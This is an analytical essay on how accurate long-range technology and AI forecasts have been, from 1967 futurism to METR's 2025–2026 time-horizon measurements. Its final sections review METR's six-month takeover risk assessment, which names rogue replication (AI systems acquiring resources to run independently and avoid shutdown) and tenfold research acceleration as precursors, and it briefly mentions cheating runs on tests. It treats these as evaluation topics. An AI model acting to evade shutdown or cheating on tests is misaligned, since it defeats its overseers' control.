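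Forecasts of military technology scored highest. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) gathered 81 predictions about 2020 that five authors had made in the 1990s, one of them in a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, giving partial credit where a technology had only some of the predicted features, and the average score was 0.76. For a prediction to count as fully correct, the technology had to exist somewhere in the developed world as a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in at least experimental use. That standard is much easier to meet than one requiring armies to adopt the technology by a given year.

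Kott and Perconti did not compare the forecasts with a baseline. Nearly all of the 81 statements are predictions that some technology will exist, so a person in the 1990s who answered "yes" to every one would have scored about as well as the forecasters. The forecasters may still have shown knowledge in choosing which technologies to list. Testing that would require knowing what they left off, and Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone having predicted them. They call this a far more profound limitation than any problem with the scoring. It matters even more for reassuring claims, which fail when something happens that the forecaster did not expect.

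Kott and Perconti also cite a 1981 study of mental health care that avoids this problem, because it predicted that nine developments would occur by 2011 and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is some evidence of foresight at 30 years. The evidence is modest because coin tossing is again a weak baseline and there were only 18 predictions.

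### The Year 2000

One of the most famous books of professional futurism did badly by its own standard. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to rate the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges scored each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that threshold. The pervasive use of computers in business was rated among the best, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were rated among the worst.

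Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the list. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably did expect at least nine in ten to come true, rather than meaning something weaker. His evidence is the book's next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they describe as even-money bets give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities up to 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were likelier still. With 45% coming true, giving each of the hundred a 92% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.47 (lower is better), nearly twice the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

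This shows that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but not that they were ignorant. Nobody in 1967 asked other informed people to judge the same hundred innovations, so we don't know whether 45% was impressive or poor. Muehlhauser also notes that Kahn and Wiener were ambivalent about whether they were making predictions. They wrote that the uncertainty in any study looking more than five or ten years ahead is usually so large that policymakers can make little direct use of its predictions.

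### Why old forecasts teach so little

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tried to learn from records like these and mostly failed, partly because of vague wording, missing probabilities and the lack of a baseline.

Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but neither had a figure for that year, so they had to interpolate. Other forecasts in the collection concerned Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist, and gross national product, which economists have largely stopped using. The longer a forecast's horizon, the more likely it is that its subject will no longer exist in a form that anyone measures.

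Muehlhauser also questions how hard the forecasters were trying to be accurate. In most of the exercises he examined, nobody planned to score the forecasts later, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever did. Forecasters who don't expect to be scored gain more from being interesting than from being right. When one method does better than another, it is also usually impossible to tell why from these studies, because the organisers did not assign people to methods at random. For example, the gap between trend analysis and experts in Mullins's data could come from the methods, the topics or the particular documents.

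His last difficulty is that Tetlock chose questions with clear answers and usable base rates, while the questions that matter to a grantmaker often have neither. Some are about events that have never happened. Forecasts about AI catastrophe have the same problem, so even a convincing record on elections or population growth would be weak evidence that those forecasts are reliable.

These obstacles limit the pessimists too, since most of the old records can't show that long-range forecasters were useless either.

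### Karnofsky and Luu on famous futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, thinks that people exaggerate how bad the record is. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was answering a common objection to taking forecasts about advanced AI seriously, which is that past thinkers were hopeless at predicting the distant future. To avoid choosing people who were famous for being right, he picked the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then asked the consultancy Arb Research to mark predictions from their non-fiction. The results for predictions at least 30 years ahead were as follows:

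| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky finds a hit rate near one half impressive for predictions as detailed as Asimov's. He considers Clarke's record solid and Heinlein's really bad. He argues that forecasts of AI should do better because they draw on surveys, long reports and training in probability, while the novelists were making casual remarks.

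The essayist and programmer Dan Luu disagrees. According to Linch's (2022) summary of his essay, Luu examined past predictions in detail and concluded that futurists' record is quite bad overall. He takes this as evidence against current attempts to predict the distant future in order to improve it. Luu was interested in people who forecast the problems of the next 10 to 50 years to decide what to work on. Hardly any of them have been forecasting long enough to have a record, so the records of earlier futurists have to stand in.

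The two can disagree so widely because nothing in the data separates "fine" from "bad". Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark and relies on his own sense of how difficult the predictions were. Small scoring choices also change the result. If ambiguous cases count as misses, Asimov's share of correct predictions falls from 44% to 35%. Most of the predictions also had no clear date. Arb assigned these the author's average horizon, so some of the hits may be events the author expected much sooner or later.

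Karnofsky's argument from effort is weaker than his argument from hit rates. *The Year 2000* drew on five years of work by Kahn's research institute and had a hit rate of about 45%, roughly the same as Asimov and Clarke managed in essays and interviews. The predictions differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that the extra work helped. Karnofsky also cites two assessments of predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, while those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as they were right. The 2019 predictions may have been bolder, but we would expect such a drop if accuracy falls between ten and twenty years.

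Karnofsky argues that the possibility of transformative AI deserves serious attention if forecasts of it have even a 50% chance of being right, which seems right. A reassuring claim needs to be far more reliable than that, just as people wouldn't board an aircraft with only a 50% chance of arriving safely. So even if Karnofsky is right about the futurists and Luu is wrong, their record doesn't support relying on a forecast that AI will be safe in ten or thirty years.

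### The conditions for long-range skill

The best result at 25 years came from a subject that changes slowly, has causes specialists understand, and allows precise questions. AI safety only partly meets these conditions.

Unlike a country's nuclear status, which changes slowly, the limits of AI systems change within months. Laws and international agreements change more slowly, so a forecaster might have some skill at predicting which countries will regulate AI. But whether those laws would prevent a disaster depends on the technology.

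Information technology has been the easiest kind to predict. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts in *The Year 2000* were accurate, against less than half in other fields, and the military forecasts averaged 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. Albright attributes the success of the computing and communications forecasts to steady gains in performance and falling costs that were already visible in 1967. Similar trends could make AI's abilities more predictable than most technology. But because these trends point to growing abilities, they support a reassuring claim only if severe harm requires abilities that AI will still lack when the period ends. Forecasters have nothing like the four questions about nuclear weapons for predicting what an AI system would do with such abilities. Those questions work because a country without a weapons programme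 can't build a bomb, and no one has identified a condition whose absence would rule out an AI disaster for ten years.

Precision is the easiest condition to satisfy. A forecaster can replace "AI will be safe" with a probability that, before the end of 2036, an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will kill more than a thousand people. Anyone could check such a forecast, but almost nobody makes reassuring claims in this form. The question about nuclear war was just as precise, though, and after 25 years it was still unclear who had judged the risk correctly.

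The proliferation experts also had the advantage of being able to compare many cases. They showed skill by picking three countries out of about twenty. A forecast about a global AI catastrophe concerns one world, so it allows no such comparison. Forecasters could show skill on smaller questions with many cases, such as which AI systems will cause serious accidents or which companies' safeguards will fail. Nobody has yet done that at ten years, and success would only partly carry over to forecasting catastrophe, just as the proliferation experts' success did not show that they were right about nuclear war.

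## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Over horizons from a few months to about three years, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests with checkable answers. They have overestimated progress on self-driving cars, and some of the people who follow AI most closely expected more progress in 2025 than there was. The underestimates matter more for safety because many reassurances are claims that AI can't yet do some dangerous thing and won't be able to before a later date. If AI improves faster than expected, such a claim can fail before that date.

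Few forecasts of AI progress can yet be checked against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. It adds that leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A benchmark may therefore be out of use before a five-year forecast of its scores can be checked.

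### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned through the prediction company Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best system then solved about 7%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, which nearly matched their forecast of about 52% for 2025. They came closer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where they predicted 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%.

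In his review a year later, Steinhardt wrote that he had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. He also reported one result where progress was slower than forecast, which was how well image-recognition systems withstand small changes made to a picture to fool them. This was only one benchmark, but it was the most relevant to safety, because safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them. A reassuring claim that relied on both kinds of forecast would have underestimated AI's capabilities and overestimated its robustness.

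### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented results for forecasts about three years ahead come from the tournament on threats to humanity described earlier. Participants made forecasts between June and October 2022, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

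Both groups of participants underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened on MATH, on MMLU, on a reading test called QuALITY, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
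|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they were correlated. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they were strongly correlated, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The four errors in the table therefore mostly reflect one large mistake about the general pace of progress. Reassuring claims about AI share this weakness, because someone who is wrong about the pace will be wrong about hacking, biology and self-improvement in the same year.

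The experts did better on these four questions, but across all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat a forecast of "no change" or one that extended the trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat the trend.

On the AI benchmarks alone, predicting "no change" would have been very inaccurate. "AI still won't be able to do that" is a forecast of no change, and it seems more credible than it should because such forecasts usually come true in some other subjects.

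The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Because the participants overestimated machines that companies had to build at industrial scale and underestimated software, scepticism about new technology alone does not explain their errors.

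### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. Most of its questions run to 2030 or 2040. A few have already resolved, well ahead of the panel's expectations.

In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030, within weeks of the survey closing.

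The jump was smaller than it looks. A reader of that post pointed out that the subset had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to those AI had already solved. With so few problems, luck can move a score by several percentage points. The experts were still wrong, because they expected a gain of this size to take five years.

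A larger miss concerned mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Victoria Bazir's summary, the experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026 with the help of AI. The experts' 20%, if spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, implies about a 5% chance of success by November 2026. One event at 5% doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but this one fits a pattern.

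The panel's spring 2026 survey used a measure from METR, which tests AI systems on more than a hundred software tasks. METR estimates, mostly from trials, how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating an AI's chance of success to that time, and finds the time at which the chance is 50% or 80%. METR calls the result a "time horizon", but this section calls it "task length" to avoid confusion with how far ahead a forecast extends. An 80% task length of two hours means the AI is expected to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI usually needs much less time.

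*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of the longest 80% task length on record by the end of the year. They were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

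*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time of task length at about 210 days and the 2025 doubling time at about 135 days. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the older rate gives 3.5 hours at the end of December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted, while the 2025 rate gives 5.6 hours. This suggests that the forecasts went wrong because their medians implied a return to the older pace, whether or not the forecasters reasoned this way.

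Part of the surprise came from slow measurement rather than fast progress. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against treating its page as a complete record of the most capable models and says that a measurement can be published long after it starts. The panel's starting point of 1.5 hours was probably already out of date.

By September the panel's forecasts looked far too low. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), gives a reconstruction for 1 September that converts scores on an index of many benchmarks into task length and puts the best models at 26.7 hours. That is about eight times the experts' forecast for the end of December. The median expert in the spring survey had expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Naam distrusts such reconstructions as a guide to real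 work, for reasons discussed below, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until the autumn. But the year-end forecasts would be too low even if the reconstruction were several times too high.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on forecasting AI and is now at METR, had more information than most of the panel but made the same kind of mistake. On 14 January 2026, when the record for the longest 50% task length was about five hours, she published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure because progress seemed to have sped up recently. She gave a 20% chance that the length would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40.

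Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, abandoned the forecast. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate alone was weak evidence, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She put more weight on the individual tasks. The suite had 19 that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

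Cotra had already forecast more progress than the trend implied, so a forecaster who extrapolated it mechanically would have been even further off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR report from November that helps explain why. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Extrapolating the trend is the best simple rule anyone has found for forecasting AI progress, but it underestimates progress when the trend gets steeper.

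Other close observers also revised their forecasts toward faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revised an earlier expectation that progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, predicting instead that it would be faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI coding had improved faster than its forecasters expected over three to five months, even though events were moving at roughly 65% of the pace in their own AI 2027 scenario.

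Longer-range forecasts have moved earlier too. Sarma and colleagues report that a large survey of AI researchers had a median date of 2060 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and that the median moved to 2047 when the survey was repeated a year later. If forecasters use all the available information, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, so repeated moves in one direction suggest bias, though this is weaker evidence than a comparison of forecasts with outcomes. Individual forecasters also revise in different directions. When LEAP asked the same experts and superforecasters about AI's impact in 2040 nine months apart, 15% raised their estimate by more than one point on a ten-point scale and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

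The measure itself has problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time horizon by the same amount is harder at some lengths than at others. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30, so the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early growth was therefore easier to achieve, and the growth since then is more impressive because recent models have had to cross the harder range.

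### Errors in the other direction

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which leaves safety measures behind. Experts do often underestimate progress, but there are exceptions, even among forecasts about benchmarks.

In December 2024, Cotra predicted scores on a set of benchmarks for the end of 2025, and nearly all of her predictions were too high. The exception was FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. She also expected the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. The organisers may have understated the starting figure, which would account for part of the gap.

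ryan_greenblatt had likewise seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% task length of eight hours by August. The best model released that month, GPT-5, managed about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, which was far from the jump those arguments had suggested.

Predictions about machines in the physical world have a worse record of being too optimistic. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it did not start even a small service until 2025. Adoption can also lag far behind ability. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years on, hospitals still train and employ them. These examples are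 famous because they were wrong, so they show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

Forecasts can also become famous because they succeeded, so the famous ones may be more accurate than most. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* is an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about his year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. His section on 2022 included "bureaucracies" of AI systems, an idea close to the software that now lets AI agents divide up work. The interview also covers predictions that failed. But people discuss his forecast partly because so much of it held up, and forecasters whose similar predictions went badly don't get interviewed about them.

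The tendency to underestimate progress extends beyond benchmarks, since Cotra's revenue forecast was also too low, but it doesn't apply to every area. It is strongest for software, especially mathematics and programming, and seems to reverse where progress depends on building machines or changing how institutions work. Almost no forecasts of wider economic effects can be scored yet. The earliest of LEAP's forecasts on junior hiring at technology companies, company valuations and data centres are for the end of 2026.

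### Do benchmark gains overstate real ability?

Sceptics could reply that these surprises matter little, because AI does far better on tests than at real work. Naam makes this case with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that benchmark scores overstate the length of task the companies' models can complete in practice, at 80% success, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's AI reaches 80% success only on internal tasks that would take a human about 12 minutes or less. He adds that between June and October, the task length OpenAI's AI could handle internally grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

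METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score, while real work depends on context and on other people. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it scores substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In November METR published a new version of its measure with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

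Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two of the six lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores and are nearly tied. On the real tasks, one scored 17 percentage points below the other, so a benchmark average evidently misses something that matters to an employer.

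Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to bad tasks. Suppose 15% of the tasks people give an AI inside a company are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete. The AI must then succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A few more such tasks would push the measured task length towards zero, however capable the AI was. Naam discusses this objection, but it is hard to settle without a record of which tasks people could have done.

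Real performance is also rising. In the data that Naam uses, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, so it provides little evidence about work that requires judgment.

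METR's tasks may understate what AI can do on some kinds of work. A Redwood Research author estimates that the 50% task length is around 20 times longer on large programming jobs with easily checked results than on METR's suite. The author had expected it to be about four times longer.

The sceptics are right that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in an ordinary job. But the forecasters were asked to predict the scores, and they got them wrong. The gap between scores and usefulness is also reassuring only about harms that require the kind of judgment AI still lacks. Someone breaking into a computer system finds out quickly whether an attempt worked and can try again, so hacking is more like a METR task than like running a department. Anyone who claims that AI can't yet do something harmful should therefore say which kind of task the harm involves.

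### What a "not yet" has been worth

One-year forecasts that AI would stay just short of the next step have recently been very unreliable. Cotra's forecast held for seven weeks, and AI nearly reached the LEAP panel's year-end figures before the panel's survey closed. Such forecasts were more reliable in 2025, since several well-informed people expected more progress than occurred.

One-year forecasts about abilities much further away have held up. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully take over AI research and development by the end of the year. In March, after briefly wondering whether 10% was too high, she again thought it was about right. METR (2026) concluded in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate such research, though METR was uncertain. If the year ends without this happening, that outcome will have been only 1.8 times as likely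 under a 10% forecast as under a 50% forecast, so even a correct "not yet" is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

The faster AI progresses, the further beyond its current abilities a dangerous task must be for "AI can't do this yet" to stay true for a year. The length of tasks AI can handle grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the historical doubling time of 210 days, and about 6.5-fold at the 2025 rate. Cotra's revised guess for the end of 2026 was more than 20 times the January record. So if a dangerous task was ten times as long as AI could handle, the claim would have held for a year at the two slower rates but failed at the rate she came to expect for 2026.

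Over three years, the same rates multiply task length by about 37, 280 and 8,000. Nobody can confirm the last figure, and tasks that long may not be meaningful, but a modest disagreement about speed still becomes an enormous one about ability. This also helps explain the tournament results. On the four questions about mathematics and language, which looked up to about three years ahead, superforecasters were on average 90% confident that AI would not do what it then did, and domain experts were 75% confident. Four related questions are too few to establish a general error rate, but they show that proven forecasters were confident and wrong within three years about software, the kind of AI progress that has been easiest to measure.

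## When evaluators said AI was low-risk for the coming months, were they right?

As far as anyone can tell, the evaluators were right, because no AI catastrophe followed any of the assessments METR and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026. The claims supporting those assessments were less reliable. OpenAI's public models stayed under the limit METR had set for six months of progress, but in the same period Anthropic built a model that probably exceeded METR's worst case. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings between February and August 2026, and METR later judged it plausible that the company had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

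### METR's six-month forecast

In its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, METR also considered models that did not exist yet, and found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create the dangers it was looking for. METR called the assessment a big step forward in its *Progress Report* (2025), but warned that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

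"Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, with no change to the model's design or access that would matter for risk. METR later recognised a circularity in this. Even if slightly better models are safe, readers can't know how long that assurance will last, since OpenAI might make that much progress in three months or in twelve. METR's next assessment, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, therefore covered a fixed period of six months.

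METR looked for two abilities it considered precursors to an AI takeover. One was making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise setting off a very rapid rise in AI ability. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and avoid being shut down. METR reasoned that if AI had neither ability, the risk of a takeover was probably low, although there might be routes to disaster it had not considered.

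On METR's 170 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% task length of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To check whether its own choices had made the model look weaker than it was, METR left out seven faulty tasks and counted cheating runs as successes. The estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

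METR then estimated how much better OpenAI's models could get. It resampled its data many times (bootstrapping), and each resample gave a slightly different task length for the model and growth rate for OpenAI's models over the previous years. METR projected each task length forward at its matching growth rate, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model for two months. Its worst case for each future date was the 97.5th percentile, which only one projection in forty exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

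Other ways of extrapolating would have given different answers, so METR used a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours, which it believed most reasonable extrapolations would stay below. Confidential information from OpenAI supported that choice, so outsiders can't fully check it.

METR then reasoned from what AI could do to what harm it could cause. An AI with a 50% task length of 20 hours fails half the time at tasks that long, and METR expected it to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long, so it needs supervision. METR estimated that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Someone who has to check everything therefore can't work ten times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. Rogue replication would require an AI to run complex operations while police and fraud investigators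 tried to stop it. METR also expected AI to do worse in real settings than on its tests, because agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine.

From all this METR concluded that the takeover risk from "on-trend" agents OpenAI might develop in the next six months was very low. The condition matters a great deal. A trend-break is a departure from the past rate of progress large enough to void an extrapolation, and METR said that it could not rule one out. Written in full, the risk is

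P(takeover) = P(on trend) × P(takeover, if on trend) + P(trend-break) × P(takeover, if trend-break).

METR judged one of these four quantities, the chance of a takeover if progress stayed on trend. It said it hoped to work with developers in future to assess how likely breaks from the trend were. It also acknowledged that people had been making projections from its measure for only about eight months.

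### The limit on ability

METR later estimated the task length of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (released in February 2026) at about six and a half hours each. That is half the worst case and a third of the ceiling, so the limit held for the OpenAI models that METR publicly measured.

Those figures were still high compared with the trend. If task length had doubled every four months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level, the faster of the two rates METR was considering, it would have reached about 6.4 hours in late April. GPT-5.2 reached that length in December. The comparison is rough, because METR revised its test suite in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. But it suggests that the limit held because METR had set it generously.

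Anthropic's models came closer. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was just below the worst case for April, though the confidence interval extended far above it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covered Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that this was the first model in the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable, which begins at 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the revised suite were that long. If METR had made its claim about the whole industry, the worst case for April would probably have been exceeded that month, and nobody could say whether the 20-hour ceiling had been exceeded too.

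Mythos Preview did stay within METR's expectations for reliability. METR had suggested that an AI at the 20-hour ceiling would have an 80% task length of around five hours, and it estimated just over three hours for an early version of Mythos Preview.

METR's tests were poorly suited to detecting a breach of the ceiling, because the ceiling was close to the longest task length they could measure. In November 2025, METR built a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. Its task length was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with the faulty tasks removed. An AI could therefore reach a measured task length of 20 hours only by doing better on some tasks than any model had before. METR denied that the suite was saturated, and at the time the tests could still measure task lengths longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

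The limit also looks less secure for some kinds of work than for METR's tasks as a whole. METR expected AI to keep failing more than half the time at 20-hour jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. A few months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described AI agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress took little effort to verify. Some of these projects involved recreating complex programs without access to their source code, much like the Flash example. METR did not say in that report how often the agents succeeded or which company had made them. The forecast for OpenAI may still have been correct on average, but it would have misled anyone who used it to rule out every 20-hour task.

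### The claim about harm

No AI takeover happened in the six months, so the claim about harm didn't prove false, but such a short period without a catastrophe is very little evidence for it. That outcome is only 1.05 times as likely if the chance of a takeover in the period was 0.1% as it is if the chance was 5%.

The reasoning can be tested a little further, because METR had named abilities that would come before a takeover. One was the ability to speed up AI research tenfold, which METR thought unlikely within six months. Nothing METR or OpenAI has published suggests that OpenAI achieved this in that time. But a year after the assessment, Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI was making researchers at Anthropic roughly ten times faster.

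Cotra started from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

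rate of discovery = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments).

Without more computing power, researchers' effective work must then increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra raised this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

Neither number is solid. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and METR has learned from its own trials to distrust people's reports of how much AI speeds them up. Both figures also concern Anthropic, while METR's forecast concerned OpenAI. But by these figures, one of METR's two danger signs was within reach about six months after the forecast ended. Anyone still quoting the November 2025 assessment in November 2026 would have been relying on a premise that may no longer have been true of the leading companies.

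The condition about trend-breaks may have failed even sooner. According to METR, the faster progress at Anthropic began in October 2025, a month before METR published its assessment of OpenAI's model. If OpenAI sped up in the same way, METR's claim didn't apply to the months it was meant to cover, and the absence of a takeover can't count as a correct prediction. METR had named algorithmic breakthroughs and large increases in computing power as possible causes of a trend-break. But by METR's account, the main cause at Anthropic was AI's help with research, which can build up gradually without any single event to alert evaluators.

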